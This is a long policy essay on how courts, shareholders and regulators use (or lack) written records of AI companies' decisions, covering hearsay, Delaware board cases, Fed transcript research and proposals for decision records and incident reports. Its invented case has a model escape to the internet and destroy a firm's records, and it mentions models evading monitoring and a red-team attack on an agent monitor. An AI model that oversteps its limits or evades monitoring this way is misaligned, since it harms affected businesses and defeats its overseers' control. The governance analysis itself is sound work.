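Even a careful record may not be usable in court. A record made outside court is usually hearsay if someone offers it to prove that its contents are true. Judges generally exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine a document.

The main exceptions to the hearsay rule make it easier to use a company's records against it than for it. If a customer sues Calder and offers an engineer's incident ticket as evidence, the ticket usually isn't hearsay, because a Calder employee wrote it as part of the job. If Calder wants to use the same ticket in its defence, it normally has to show that the ticket is a business record. The Indiana University Maurer School of Law teaches this with the example of a landlord who wants to use his own record of damage against a tenant.

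Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, defines these business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied its contents, at or near the time. The company must have kept it in the course of its regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A witness or a written certificate must confirm these conditions, and the judge can still exclude the record if the other side shows it is untrustworthy.

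Courts trust routine records because people who make them regularly develop "habits of precision" and because businesses rely on them, according to the drafters' explanation quoted in *§ 33.10 Business Records*. A company that starts writing only when it expects trouble benefits less from the hearsay exception for business records. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to let a railway use its driver's statement about a crash, because such statements were useful mainly for litigation rather than for running trains.

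This reverses the incentive from the cyberattack cases. Capital One had to give its opponents a report partly because it would have needed one for business reasons anyway. But a company can also more easily use that kind of report in its own defence, so a developer that expects its investigation to support it has a reason to write up incidents routinely.

Under Rule 803(7), if a company regularly records a certain kind of event, either side can use a missing entry as evidence that the event didn't happen. Suppose Calder writes a report on every serious incident but has none for the faulty server. A customer could use the missing report to argue that Calder never investigated the server. The missing report wouldn't be evidence of this if Calder never wrote such reports.

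A missing record can also mislead. Boeing's workers were supposed to create a record whenever they removed a door plug, so without other evidence, the lack of a record would have wrongly suggested that nobody had removed the plug that later blew out. The rule lets judges reject the absence of a record as evidence if the circumstances make it untrustworthy.

### When the law required a record

Courts are stricter when the law required a company to make the record. US employers must record their workers' hours. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the Supreme Court held that workers whose employer had failed to keep proper records needed only enough evidence for a reasonable estimate of how long they had worked, which the employer then had to rebut. Otherwise the employer would have profited from its failure to keep those records.

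The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Tyson hadn't recorded how long each worker at an Iowa pork plant spent putting on and taking off protective gear. The workers' expert studied 744 video recordings and estimated an average of 18 minutes a day in some departments and about 21 in another. The Court let the workers rely on those averages and upheld a verdict of about $2.9 million.

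If a law required Calder to record why it released each model, judges might treat a missing record in a similar way. But reasons are harder to estimate than hours. An expert can estimate unrecorded hours by timing other workers as they put on the same gear, but studying other meetings wouldn't show why Calder's chief executive overruled the safety lead. A court could instead make Calder prove that it had considered the risk, which would be difficult without notes.

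### The WilmerHale review at trial

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman tested whether a company could benefit in court from an investigation whose findings it had mostly kept private. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that a judge ordered OpenAI in July 2025 to hand over documents about Altman's dismissal. Musk could therefore get evidence about the dismissal whether or not WilmerHale, the law firm that ran the investigation, had written a report.

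In February 2026 Musk asked the court to keep WilmerHale's findings from the jury. He argued that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary while limiting his ability to examine the review's scope and independence, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026). He also argued that jurors might defer to a famous law firm instead of judging the facts themselves.

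Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely agreed on 25 March in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that the company had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She reasoned that the court would need "a mini-trial on the investigation itself" if OpenAI used the scope or nature of the review to support its case. She also saw no basis for admitting five exhibits, including OpenAI's press release about the results.

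Gonzalez Rogers did not cite WilmerHale's oral delivery of its findings, or the lack of a written report, as a reason for excluding the evidence. She might well have excluded a written report too. Jurors would still have needed to hear whom the lawyers interviewed, what they were asked to examine and how independent they were. OpenAI would also have struggled to present a one-off report by outside lawyers as a routine business record.

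Even when a written record exists, a court may not consider it. In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers limited evidence about the California and Delaware attorneys general, who had not objected to OpenAI's restructuring. She excluded the written record, including OpenAI's memorandum with California, because nobody from either office was due to testify. The documents would have given one side's view of the negotiations without any chance to cross-examine.

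The trial didn't settle whether Altman had misled the old board. On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was unanimous but advisory. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

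### Board minutes that don't mention safety

Delaware's courts give company directors the strongest reason to keep written records. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Under *Caremark* (1996) and later cases, directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a way of hearing about serious risks, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore it. Shareholders rarely win such cases, because they must prove more than carelessness.

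In 2015, Blue Bell ice cream infected people with listeria, and three of them died. A shareholder, Jack Marchand, obtained the company's board minutes and sued. The minutes contained no sign that the directors regularly discussed food safety, or that managers had told them about worrying test results in the preceding years. The board had no food safety committee and no schedule for considering the subject.

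A lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was central to its business. The directors pointed out that managers followed food regulations and reported on the company's operations. The court replied that the board itself had to make an effort to monitor safety, and that the minutes supported the claim that it had made none.

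*In re Boeing* (2021) was a shareholder lawsuit over two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing gave the shareholders more than 630,000 pages of records before they sued. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the main claim proceed because the records suggested that, before the second crash, the board had no committee for aircraft safety, didn't discuss safety regularly and relied on whatever managers chose to mention. One director had told journalists that the board met very quickly after the first crash, but Boeing's documents contradicted this. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, without admitting wrongdoing.

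In both cases the judges were deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so they had to interpret the facts in the shareholders' favour. A safety discussion might have taken place without appearing in the minutes, but another Delaware judge explained the risk of leaving it out in *Hughes v. Hu* (2020). If an event would be expected to leave a document and the company can't produce it, the judge can infer at this early stage that the event didn't happen.

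Good records can help directors get a lawsuit dismissed early. After hackers stole data on hundreds of millions of Marriott guests, a judge dismissed a lawsuit against the hotel company's directors in 2021, partly because board documents showed that they had received regular briefings on cybersecurity. Poor records don't always prevent dismissal. The directors of SolarWinds, a software company, had apparently heard little about cybersecurity before a major attack, but a judge dismissed the case against them in 2022 because the judge saw no bad faith.

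Delaware law also requires one of a company's officers to record the proceedings of its board meetings. The requirement doesn't specify how detailed the record must be, and it doesn't cover a meeting of three executives like Calder's.

### What shareholders can inspect

Marchand got Blue Bell's minutes under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets shareholders inspect certain records for a proper purpose. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing needs a "credible basis" for suspecting it but doesn't have to prove it.

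The courts had already been rewarding companies that kept formal records. In a 2019 case against Palantir, a software company, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder see emails because Palantir had conducted important business by email. The court indicated that a company with proper minutes and resolutions can usually limit the inspection to those.

Delaware amended section 220 in March 2025 and turned much of this approach into a fixed list of records. Shareholders can now normally inspect board and committee minutes, materials given to directors in connection with their decisions, and a few other formal documents. They must describe their purpose and the records they want "with reasonable particularity". To get anything else, such as a particular set of emails, they must show a compelling need and offer clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential.

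If a company doesn't have minutes, a judge can order it to produce their "functional equivalent", such as an email from one director to another summarising a meeting. Keeping minutes therefore gives a company a better chance of keeping its emails private.

Shareholders who ask to inspect a company's records still need fairly little evidence to justify a suspicion of wrongdoing. In May 2025 a Delaware judge ruled that lawsuits and investigations by governments gave a shareholder enough reason to inspect Amazon's records for possible antitrust violations. The judge applied the old version of section 220 because the shareholder had asked before the amendments, but the amended version also requires a proper purpose. A shareholder in an AI company might point to the FTC's inquiry, though a report that merely says an investigation exists is weaker evidence than a lawsuit.

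Shareholders can sometimes read legal advice too. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court let Walmart's shareholders, who had shown good cause, see some privileged documents about how the company had handled an investigation into bribery in Mexico. Walmart had documents to produce, but if lawyers brief a board only aloud and the minutes contain a single line, even a shareholder who overcomes privilege will learn very little.

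The amendments give a board good reason to keep minutes but little reason to make them detailed. Directors worried about another *Marchand* will want the minutes to show that they discussed safety, when they did so and which papers they read. They may be less willing to record who objected. The amendments also make it harder for shareholders to obtain a warning that never reached the board, because it is likely to be in the ordinary emails and messages that the new list leaves out.

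### One decision with three different records

Suppose Calder is a Delaware company and its full board, not just three executives, decides whether to release the model. The safety lead wants a three-week delay to repeat the suspect tests. The head of research explains that engineers have fixed the server, and the directors approve the release. Four months later, the model breaks into systems at Tarn, an invented shipping company, and deletes the company's delivery records. On 1 March Tarn threatens to sue Calder in federal court for $30 million. A Calder shareholder considers suing the directors in Delaware.

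**Calder has full minutes.** Tarn can use them to prove that the board heard a warning and overruled it, which may hurt Calder badly. But Calder can also use them to show why the directors thought the risk was acceptable, if it routinely keeps minutes and somebody wrote these up promptly. The shareholder will find it hard to argue that the board ignored safety, because directors aren't liable just for making a decision that turns out badly.

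**An executive deletes the minutes on 3 March.** Calder had to preserve them from 1 March at the latest. If a director still has an emailed copy, the minutes aren't lost and Rule 37(e) doesn't apply, though the judge may punish the attempt in another way. If every copy is gone and the executive meant to keep them from Tarn, the judge may tell jurors they can assume the minutes would have damaged Calder (an adverse inference), or could even decide the case for Tarn. Delaware's own rule is stricter because it allows an adverse inference for reckless as well as deliberate destruction.

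**Nobody took minutes.** No existing record was lost, so Tarn can't ask for a penalty under Rule 37(e). It can still question everyone who attended, and the safety lead may remember the objection well. Calder's directors can also describe their reasons, but jurors may not believe them. The shareholder can ask for other records, and if there are none, a judge may infer that the board never discussed safety.

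| | Full minutes | Minutes deleted after the threat | No minutes ever made |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How Tarn proves the warning** | The minutes | Surviving copies, witnesses, perhaps an adverse inference | Witnesses and any stray messages |
| **How Calder proves its reasons** | The minutes and witnesses | Witnesses whom jurors may distrust | Witnesses |
| **Penalty under Rule 37(e)** | None | Possible, up to losing the case | None |
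| **What the shareholder can inspect** | Minutes and board papers | Board papers and any substitute for the minutes | Board papers and any substitute for minutes |
| **Likely early inference about the board** | It considered safety | The minutes were unfavourable | It may not have discussed safety |

Deleting the minutes is clearly the worst choice. Whether Calder would prefer full minutes or none depends on how good its reasons for the release were. If the directors questioned the safety lead carefully and had evidence that the remaining risk was small, minutes would help them against both Tarn and the shareholder. If they approved the release because a competitor was about to launch, having no minutes would make Tarn's case harder to prove but leave the directors more exposed to the shareholder.

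If the three executives make the decision without the board, as they did in the original case, Calder has even less reason to write it down. Delaware law doesn't require minutes of their meeting, and the shareholder normally couldn't use section 220 to get their messages about it. The shareholder could still argue that the board should have had a way of hearing about the safety lead's objection. But the directors could defend themselves by showing that they received regular safety reports, even if none of those reports mentioned the objection.

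## Does a duty to write make people less candid?

People speak differently when they expect outsiders to read their words. When members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee learned that the public would see transcripts of their meetings, they prepared more, asked fewer questions and disagreed with their chairman less often. How much a duty to write would make people at an AI company less candid depends on who could read the record and what those readers could do with it.

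Candid discussion includes guesses, half-formed worries and changes of mind. Suppose a law required Calder, the invented AI developer, to record its release decisions. The safety lead would know that an early hunch that a test was unreliable could turn up in a lawsuit, and might soften it, wait for proof or keep quiet. Colleagues might stop asking naive questions. The executives could also decide on the release over lunch, then hold a short, agreeable meeting for the record. Outsiders would then be worse off than with no record, because the document would leave out the real argument and they would have little reason to doubt it.

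Alan Greenspan, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, made a similar case to Congress in 1993. He feared that publicity would reduce the record of his committee's debates to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", according to Hansen, McMahon and Prat's *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2017). Researchers were later able to check whether he was right, which is unusual.

### The transcripts nobody expected

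The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. From the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes. Members knew about the tapes but believed that staff erased them afterwards. Staff did reuse the tapes, but they kept typed transcripts. Most members learned about the transcripts in October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new meetings.

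Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they expected publication. This comparison is rarely possible in studies of candour, because private conversations usually leave no written record.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used this accident to test Greenspan's prediction. They looked at meetings from 1989 to 1997, in which Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members gave their views and the committee voted. After 1993, members were less likely to speak against Greenspan's proposal, after allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. The formal votes, which the Fed had published all along, showed no such effect. This suggests the transcripts caused the change in what people said.

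The raw numbers are harder to interpret. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, used data that Ellen Meade had collected to compare the four years before 1993 with the four years after. Voting members spoke against Greenspan's proposal in 48 of 325 opinions in the earlier period (15%) and 27 of 320 in the later one (8%). But dissenting votes also fell, from 35 to 13, although they were no more public than before. Economic conditions may explain that drop, or the committee may have become more agreeable for another reason, such as Greenspan's growing authority. Swank and colleagues checked whether interest-rate decisions had become easier after 1993 and found no sign that they had.

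### More homework, fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues used computer text analysis to measure many more aspects of the discussion. In the part of the meeting where members debated interest rates, the average member spoke 30% more words after the change and used 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members seem to have read out longer prepared speeches and argued less with one another.

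A simple comparison of before and after can mislead, though. The Fed lightly edited the later transcripts, perhaps removing small interruptions, and the economy was changing too. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared members with one another. They reasoned that newcomers have more to gain from impressing outsiders than veterans do, so publication should affect newcomers most. Their main analysis covers the 19 members who were in office when the news broke, and uses this equation:

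$$y_{it}=\alpha_i+\delta_t+\eta E_{it}+\varphi\,(T_t\times E_{it})+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *y* is a measure such as the number of questions that member *i* asked at meeting *t*. α accounts for each member's usual habits, and δ accounts for anything that affected everyone at that meeting. *E* is the member's years of experience at the Fed, *T* is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before, and ε is random variation. The important number is φ, which measures how much the effect of experience changed once members expected publication.

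φ was −0.21 for the count of numbers used in the discussion of the economy. A newcomer's count therefore rose by about four (20 × 0.21) compared with that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. That rise is about half the average count before 1993. The table gives the main results for the same 20-year gap.

| Change in newcomers compared with veterans | Discussion of the economy | Debate on interest rates |
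|---|---|---|
| **Numbers used** | Up 48% | Up 78% |
| **Separate statements** | No clear change | Down 34% |
| **Questions asked** | No clear change | Down 52% |
| **Choice of topics** | Less like their colleagues' | Narrower, and on one measure more like their colleagues' |

Members spend weeks preparing for the discussion of the economy, but in the debate on rates they have to react to the chairman's proposal. Publication apparently made newcomers prepare more for the first and conform more in the second. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost no effect, so the pattern probably didn't predate the real change.

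The evidence for conformity is weaker on open disagreement, which is the most important point. By the computer's estimate, newcomers became only about three percentage points more likely than veterans to go along with Greenspan. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's classification of who disagreed, they found no clear difference between newcomers and veterans.

To weigh the gain from preparation against the loss from conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence. They counted a member as influential if colleagues later took up the same topics. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including with Greenspan, whose choice of topics at the next meeting followed theirs 2% to 12% more closely, depending on the measure. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain was at least as large as the loss.

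For a safety decision, I would expect that trade to be less attractive.

 

Better data from Calder's safety lead would help only if the lead still spoke up when the chief executive proposed a release date. Measuring influence by the topics a person gets others to discuss can also overstate it, because a colleague can take up a subject and still ignore the warning.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, used 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 to try to estimate whether members gave better advice. They too found less disagreement after 1993, especially among the governors in Washington. They built a model in which each member has imperfect information about the economy and wants both to choose the right policy and to look competent. In the model, openness made advice worse in booms but better in recessions.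 It improved advice overall, mainly because members suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low rates to look impartial.

Nobody can observe the "right" interest rate directly, so this result depends on the model's assumptions. The model also gives equal weight to mistakes made in booms and in recessions. An AI company shouldn't weigh its mistakes equally, because releasing a dangerous AI model can do far more harm than delaying a safe one.

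### Did the real debate move elsewhere?

Greenspan also predicted that members would settle their positions privately before the meeting. Swank and colleagues argue that this happened, citing the memoir of Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, who described the governors' meeting the day before as "a much truer give-and-take" than the formal one. In their theory, people who want to look competent have a reason to hide disagreement, so if the public can watch the meeting, they first meet in private. If some members miss the earlier meeting, the group may decide with less information.

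Meyer joined after the change, so the memoir can't show whether private discussions had become more common. Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they left out the governors, who had the most opportunity to talk privately with Greenspan. Private meetings therefore can't explain all of the change in the transcripts, though some debate may well have moved into private.

As a compromise, the Bank of England has published transcripts of only the second day of its rate-setting discussions since March 2015, according to LSE. Kevin Warsh, whose review led to this policy, wanted members to argue freely first and then explain their votes on the record. In May 2026, shortly before a scheduled Senate vote on making him Fed chair, Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate, Warsh says* (2026) reported that Warsh favoured the same approach at the Fed. Donald Kohn,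 a former Fed vice chair, agreed that publication had impeded discussion "to some extent" but said members had also prepared more.

The compromise protects exploratory talk, but the record could then omit a serious objection that someone raised on the first day and dropped by the second.

### Freedom of information and the "chilling effect"

Britain's Freedom of Information Act took effect in 2005 and lets anyone request documents from public bodies. Politicians complained of a "chilling effect", meaning that people would give blander advice or stop writing it down. Tony Blair, whose government passed the Act, later said it had made people more cautious about recording decisions.

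Researchers at University College London's Constitution Unit interviewed 100 people about this for a study of central government and 20 more for another project. Robert Hazell, who led the work, distinguished between less thorough advice from officials, less frank discussion among ministers, and poorer records. The *Note of mtg between Lord Burns and Prof Hazell* (2015) records that he had found no strong evidence that the Freedom of Information Act directly caused a chilling effect. Ministers strongly believed that there was a chilling effect. Officials were more relaxed, because they knew that the public was unlikely to request any particular piece of advice.

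Kingsley Napley's *The chilling effect of the Freedom of Information Act 2000* noted that the researchers did think written records were sometimes less full and frank than the advice itself. This matters for AI companies because a duty to write should prevent good conversations from being poorly recorded. But Hazell pointed out that tighter resources and the arrival of electronic records had also made record-keeping worse.

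Ben Worthy similarly concludes in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20* (2025) that officials thought they would get into more trouble for lacking a record than for having one. Government bodies also hadn't begun to use the legal exemptions that protect policy discussions much more. That is only weak evidence of candour, though, because officials don't need an exemption to withhold something they never wrote down.

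Interviews are good at revealing motives, such as the officials' fear of having no record, but they can't show how many conversations went unrecorded. An official may not admit to evading the law, and a minister who resents requests may exaggerate their harm. The researchers also had no secret archive of earlier meetings to compare with later ones.

Public inquiries have produced more direct evidence of evasion. Worthy describes a Northern Ireland inquiry into a renewable heating subsidy, which found that people had deliberately kept no records of some meetings to frustrate freedom of information requests. During the Covid pandemic, Vaughan Gething, a Welsh minister, told colleagues "I'm deleting the messages in this group" because a request could capture them. Inquiries are held into scandals, so these cases don't show what is typical. But they support Worthy's conclusion that senior politicians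 are more likely than ordinary officials to avoid leaving records.

People may fear disclosure more than the risk warrants. A speaker in the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information's *Oral Evidence Session 20 January 2016 transcript* (2016) said that in 2015 the Information Commissioner had protected central government's private policy discussions 83% of the time. Someone deciding whether to write a frank note may still worry about the other 17% of cases.

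### Governments that require a record

The BBC's *Is this the end for the Freedom of Information Act?* proposed telling officials that they would lose their jobs if they failed to record their advice accurately. Some governments have passed milder versions of this rule.

New Zealand's Public Records Act 2005 requires public bodies to both create and maintain "full and accurate records" of their affairs, in line with normal, prudent business practice. The Chief Archivist must have each central government body's record-keeping audited every five to ten years, and breaking the Act can lead to a fine of up to NZ$10,000.

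In 2015, British Columbia's information commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, found that political staff in the Canadian province had been deleting emails they should have kept. One had deleted emails from a colleague's computer after someone requested records about a highway where many women had disappeared or been murdered. Denham recommended a legal duty to document decisions. The province passed one in 2017, and it took effect in 2019. The law makes the heads of government bodies responsible for having a suitable system for recording decisions, but it left oversight mainly to an official inside the government rather than to the independent commissioner.

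New Zealand measures compliance through these audits and regular surveys, but the auditors mainly assess whether an agency has suitable policies, staff and systems. An agency could do well on all three while its chief executive makes the hardest decisions by phone. To find missing records, an auditor would have to start with decisions that left some other trace, such as a payment or an announcement, and check whether anyone had written down the reasons.

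Neither law offers good evidence about candour. An audit can show that minutes exist, but not whether people would have spoken more freely without them. British Columbia's law also followed a public scandal, which might have changed people's habits even without the law.

### Records that people can't use against the writer

Another approach is to require or encourage a frank record and restrict its use. American aviation and healthcare have three well-known versions.

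| | What it protects | From whom | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports to NASA by pilots and other aviation staff** | The reporter's identity, and usually the reporter from a fine or suspension for an unintentional breach | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Accidents and crimes |
| **National Transportation Safety Board accident reports** | The board's conclusions | People suing for damages over the accident | Investigators' factual reports, which courts can use |
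| **Patient safety work product** | Safety analyses that a hospital prepares for an approved outside organisation | Patients who sue, disciplinary bodies and information requests | Medical records, and records that other laws require |

NASA runs the aviation scheme because pilots didn't trust the FAA, which can punish them, with reports of their own mistakes. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The scheme now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, far more than in the 1970s, though online forms and the growth of air travel have probably contributed to the increase.

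Denmark provides a better before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, who could be fined for not reporting. It also promised them confidentiality and protected them from punishment for most of the mistakes they reported. The Danish air traffic service received about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the first year after it. Such a large rise is hard to dismiss, but the law introduced the duty and the protections together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

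The ban on using the safety board's conclusions in court is different because the public can still read them. It keeps the board's investigators out of private disputes and leaves courts to judge an accident's cause for themselves. The ban has covered US air accidents for decades, so researchers have no recent period without it to use as a comparison when testing whether it makes witnesses more candid.

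Congress created the protection for patient safety work product in 2005. Hospitals can send analyses of errors to patient safety organisations, which compare them with analyses from elsewhere. In 2019 the US health department's inspector general reported that more than half of general hospitals worked with such an organisation and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. These findings don't show that staff reported more errors.

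Legal protection may not be the main thing missing. In 2012 the same inspector general found that hospital staff had failed to report 86% of the events that harmed patients to their hospitals' own reporting systems, often because they hadn't recognised them as events they should report. Protection from lawsuits can't help staff recognise such events, and it wouldn't have helped OpenAI's staff understand what they saw in May 2026.

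Protection can also leave an injured patient to work out what happened from medical records and witnesses, when the hospital's best account of the error is confidential. Hospitals and patients have fought in court over which records are protected, particularly when state law also required a report. Federal guidance now excludes records that a hospital makes to meet another legal duty.

### How much of this applies to a company facing lawsuits?

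Fed officials risked embarrassment five years later, whereas an AI company risks paying damages, and its opponents can choose the most harmful sentence from thousands of pages. Fear could therefore reduce candor more at Calder than it did at the Fed. Interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues about cyberattack investigations support this.

But the Fed published nearly every word of its meetings, whereas a decision record would leave out most of the discussion, and a regulator might be the only outsider entitled to read it. Calder's engineers could still think aloud without anyone transcribing them. The Fed studies provide little evidence about such a limited record, and are better evidence against recording and publishing whole meetings.

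Companies also differ from the Fed in how candid people were to begin with. Before 1993, Fed members spoke freely because they thought their words were private. Staff at a company that expects lawsuits are often guarded already, like the GM employees who avoided taking notes. If staff already don't write frank documents, a duty to write can't make them stop, though it could still make their conversations more cautious.

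The research on officials suggests that a duty to write can change which risk people worry about. British civil servants feared having no record because they expected to answer for its absence. Calder's staff currently have more reason to fear a bad document than a missing one, and a duty with real penalties might reverse that. Such a duty would probably work better on engineers than on executives, who, like the ministers, have more to lose and more chances to talk privately.

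The aviation schemes apply best to an engineer who reports a mistake or a near miss. They were designed to stop powerful organisations from punishing people who come forward. Giving the same protection to a chief executive's reasons for releasing a model would be harder to justify, since a decision record is partly meant to make the chief executive answer for that choice.

There is little direct evidence about candour in companies' own safety records. Device makers' internal audits may eventually provide some, if researchers compare audits written before and after FDA inspectors gained access to them. For now, the evidence gives reason to expect that a duty to write would make people somewhat less candid, especially if what they write is likely to reach a courtroom. It doesn't support the claim that they would stop recording anything useful.

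## What would a written-record rule for AI companies have to contain?

A good rule would require two documents. A company would finish a decision record before it trains, uses or releases a model, and write an investigation report after an incident or an inquiry into its leaders' conduct. A regulator would read both in full, and the public would read summaries. Researchers have proposed most of the parts of such a rule, but usually for only one of the two documents. Even *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, left out recording and reporting to keep the work manageable.

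### The main proposals

Rosenbacke and colleagues would divide a decision record into five stages: the evidence and its source, any earlier challenge, who made the decision, the chance of stopping or reversing it, and the outcome. One named person would own each decision. An independent supervisor would read everything, and the public would learn who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and how it turned out. A company could withhold details from the public for a stated reason and period, but could never hide the record's existence. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in seeing the idea adopted.

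A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965. A safety case often comes with a hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong and what the company is doing about it. A "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI researchers mostly write safety cases for finished models, so the argument amounts to saying that the tests found nothing wrong. In older industries, engineers maintain the case from the first design until they retire the system. A safety case suits a long technical argument better than a decision record does, but because it supports a single conclusion, it may not show who disagreed.

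Two other proposals deal with facts that outsiders can't see. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies report the capabilities of the models they use in-house, the tasks those models do, the safeguards, and the rules on who may use them. Some of its questions are usefully specific, such as what proportion of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs after something goes wrong: logs of everything the agent received and did, documents showing how the developer built and changed the system, and details of the tools the agent could use.

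Somebody also has to check what the company writes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent evaluators should work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one evaluator spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for a profession of private auditors with similar access.

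| Proposal | When someone writes | What they write about | Who reads the full version | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision record** (Rosenbacke and colleagues) | Before each important decision | Evidence, challenge, decider, reversibility, outcome | An independent supervisor | How to write up an investigation |
| **Safety case and hazard log** | Throughout the system's life | Why the system is safe enough, and its hazards | Depends on the industry | Who disagreed |
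| **Reports on internal use** | At intervals, or after major updates | Capabilities, uses, safeguards, internal rules | Regulators and trusted outsiders | Reasons for particular decisions |
| **Incident information** (Ezell and colleagues) | During use and after an incident | The agent's actions, system changes, tools | Investigators who ask for it | What staff knew and decided |
| **Embedded assessments** | At least every three months | Evaluators' findings and unmet recommendations | The company, with a detailed public report | Depends on the company's consent |

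### Which events should trigger the duty?

The EU's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database also includes near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared such definitions and found no widely used system for tracking near misses in AI. A rule with a narrow trigger would miss what happened at Calder, the fictional developer whose model reached the internet during tests. A rule with a very wide trigger would produce thousands of unread reports.

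A rule with two levels of duty would reduce the problem. Any employee could log a suspected incident, and whoever closed it would have to write a sentence or two giving the reason and what they checked, not just "configuration error". A full investigation would follow if a model caused harm, or if it got past a restriction or evaded monitoring without hurting anyone. Letting employees start the process matters because automatic monitors miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite research by Yan and colleagues on AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

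The rule also has to define what counts as one incident. Calder's model used the faulty server eleven times, which could be one incident or eleven. One report could cover all eleven uses if it listed each one, so that the company couldn't hide a pattern in a vague entry.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want records to cover many decisions besides releases. They point out that a release comes after potentially hundreds of earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to call minor. But if companies had to write a full record of every choice, they would soon be copying text from one record to the next. A more practical rule would require a full record only for starting a large training run, giving a new model to staff, releasing it, resuming work after an incident, and relying on a disputed test result. Smaller choices could each get a line in the hazard log.

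Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a register of AI agents, with a named owner, a one-line purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date for each. This makes sense because an agent can keep acting on an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs.

The rule needs a separate trigger for reports on inquiries into leaders' conduct. If it covered only inquiries "about safety", a board could call the problem one of trust or management, as OpenAI did in its summary of the WilmerHale review, and no report would be required. The trigger should depend on the person's job, so that a report is required for any formal inquiry into whether someone who approves models has misled the board or punished a person for raising a concern.

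Smaller developers will object to the cost, and their objection is reasonable, because a company of 40 people can't spread the work as easily as one of 4,000. Exempting companies with low revenue would be simple but could leave out a small company with a dangerous model. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer duties that grow with a model's capability, and supervisory services that several companies share. A small developer with an ordinary model might need only the incident log and a one-page record for each release.

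### When is the record due?

A company should record a decision before acting on it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) argues that a later account may be accurate, but a reader can't distinguish it from an excuse. The software Brandes designed to check such records allows them to be written up to 24 hours after a decision by default. That allowance suits a decision to stop something, since nobody should have to fill in a form before shutting down a model, but a decision to go ahead can wait until its record is written.

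An investigation needs several deadlines because some evidence disappears before anyone understands it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes an order for collecting evidence based on how quickly it disappears. At Calder, someone would save the network log on the first day, before deciding whether the event mattered. The rule could then require a short notice within three days, an interim account of the causes within 30, and a final report within 90 unless the company explains in writing why it needs longer.

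Tight deadlines encourage wrong explanations. The company should therefore be free to correct a report, provided that it keeps the earlier version.

### What should the documents contain?

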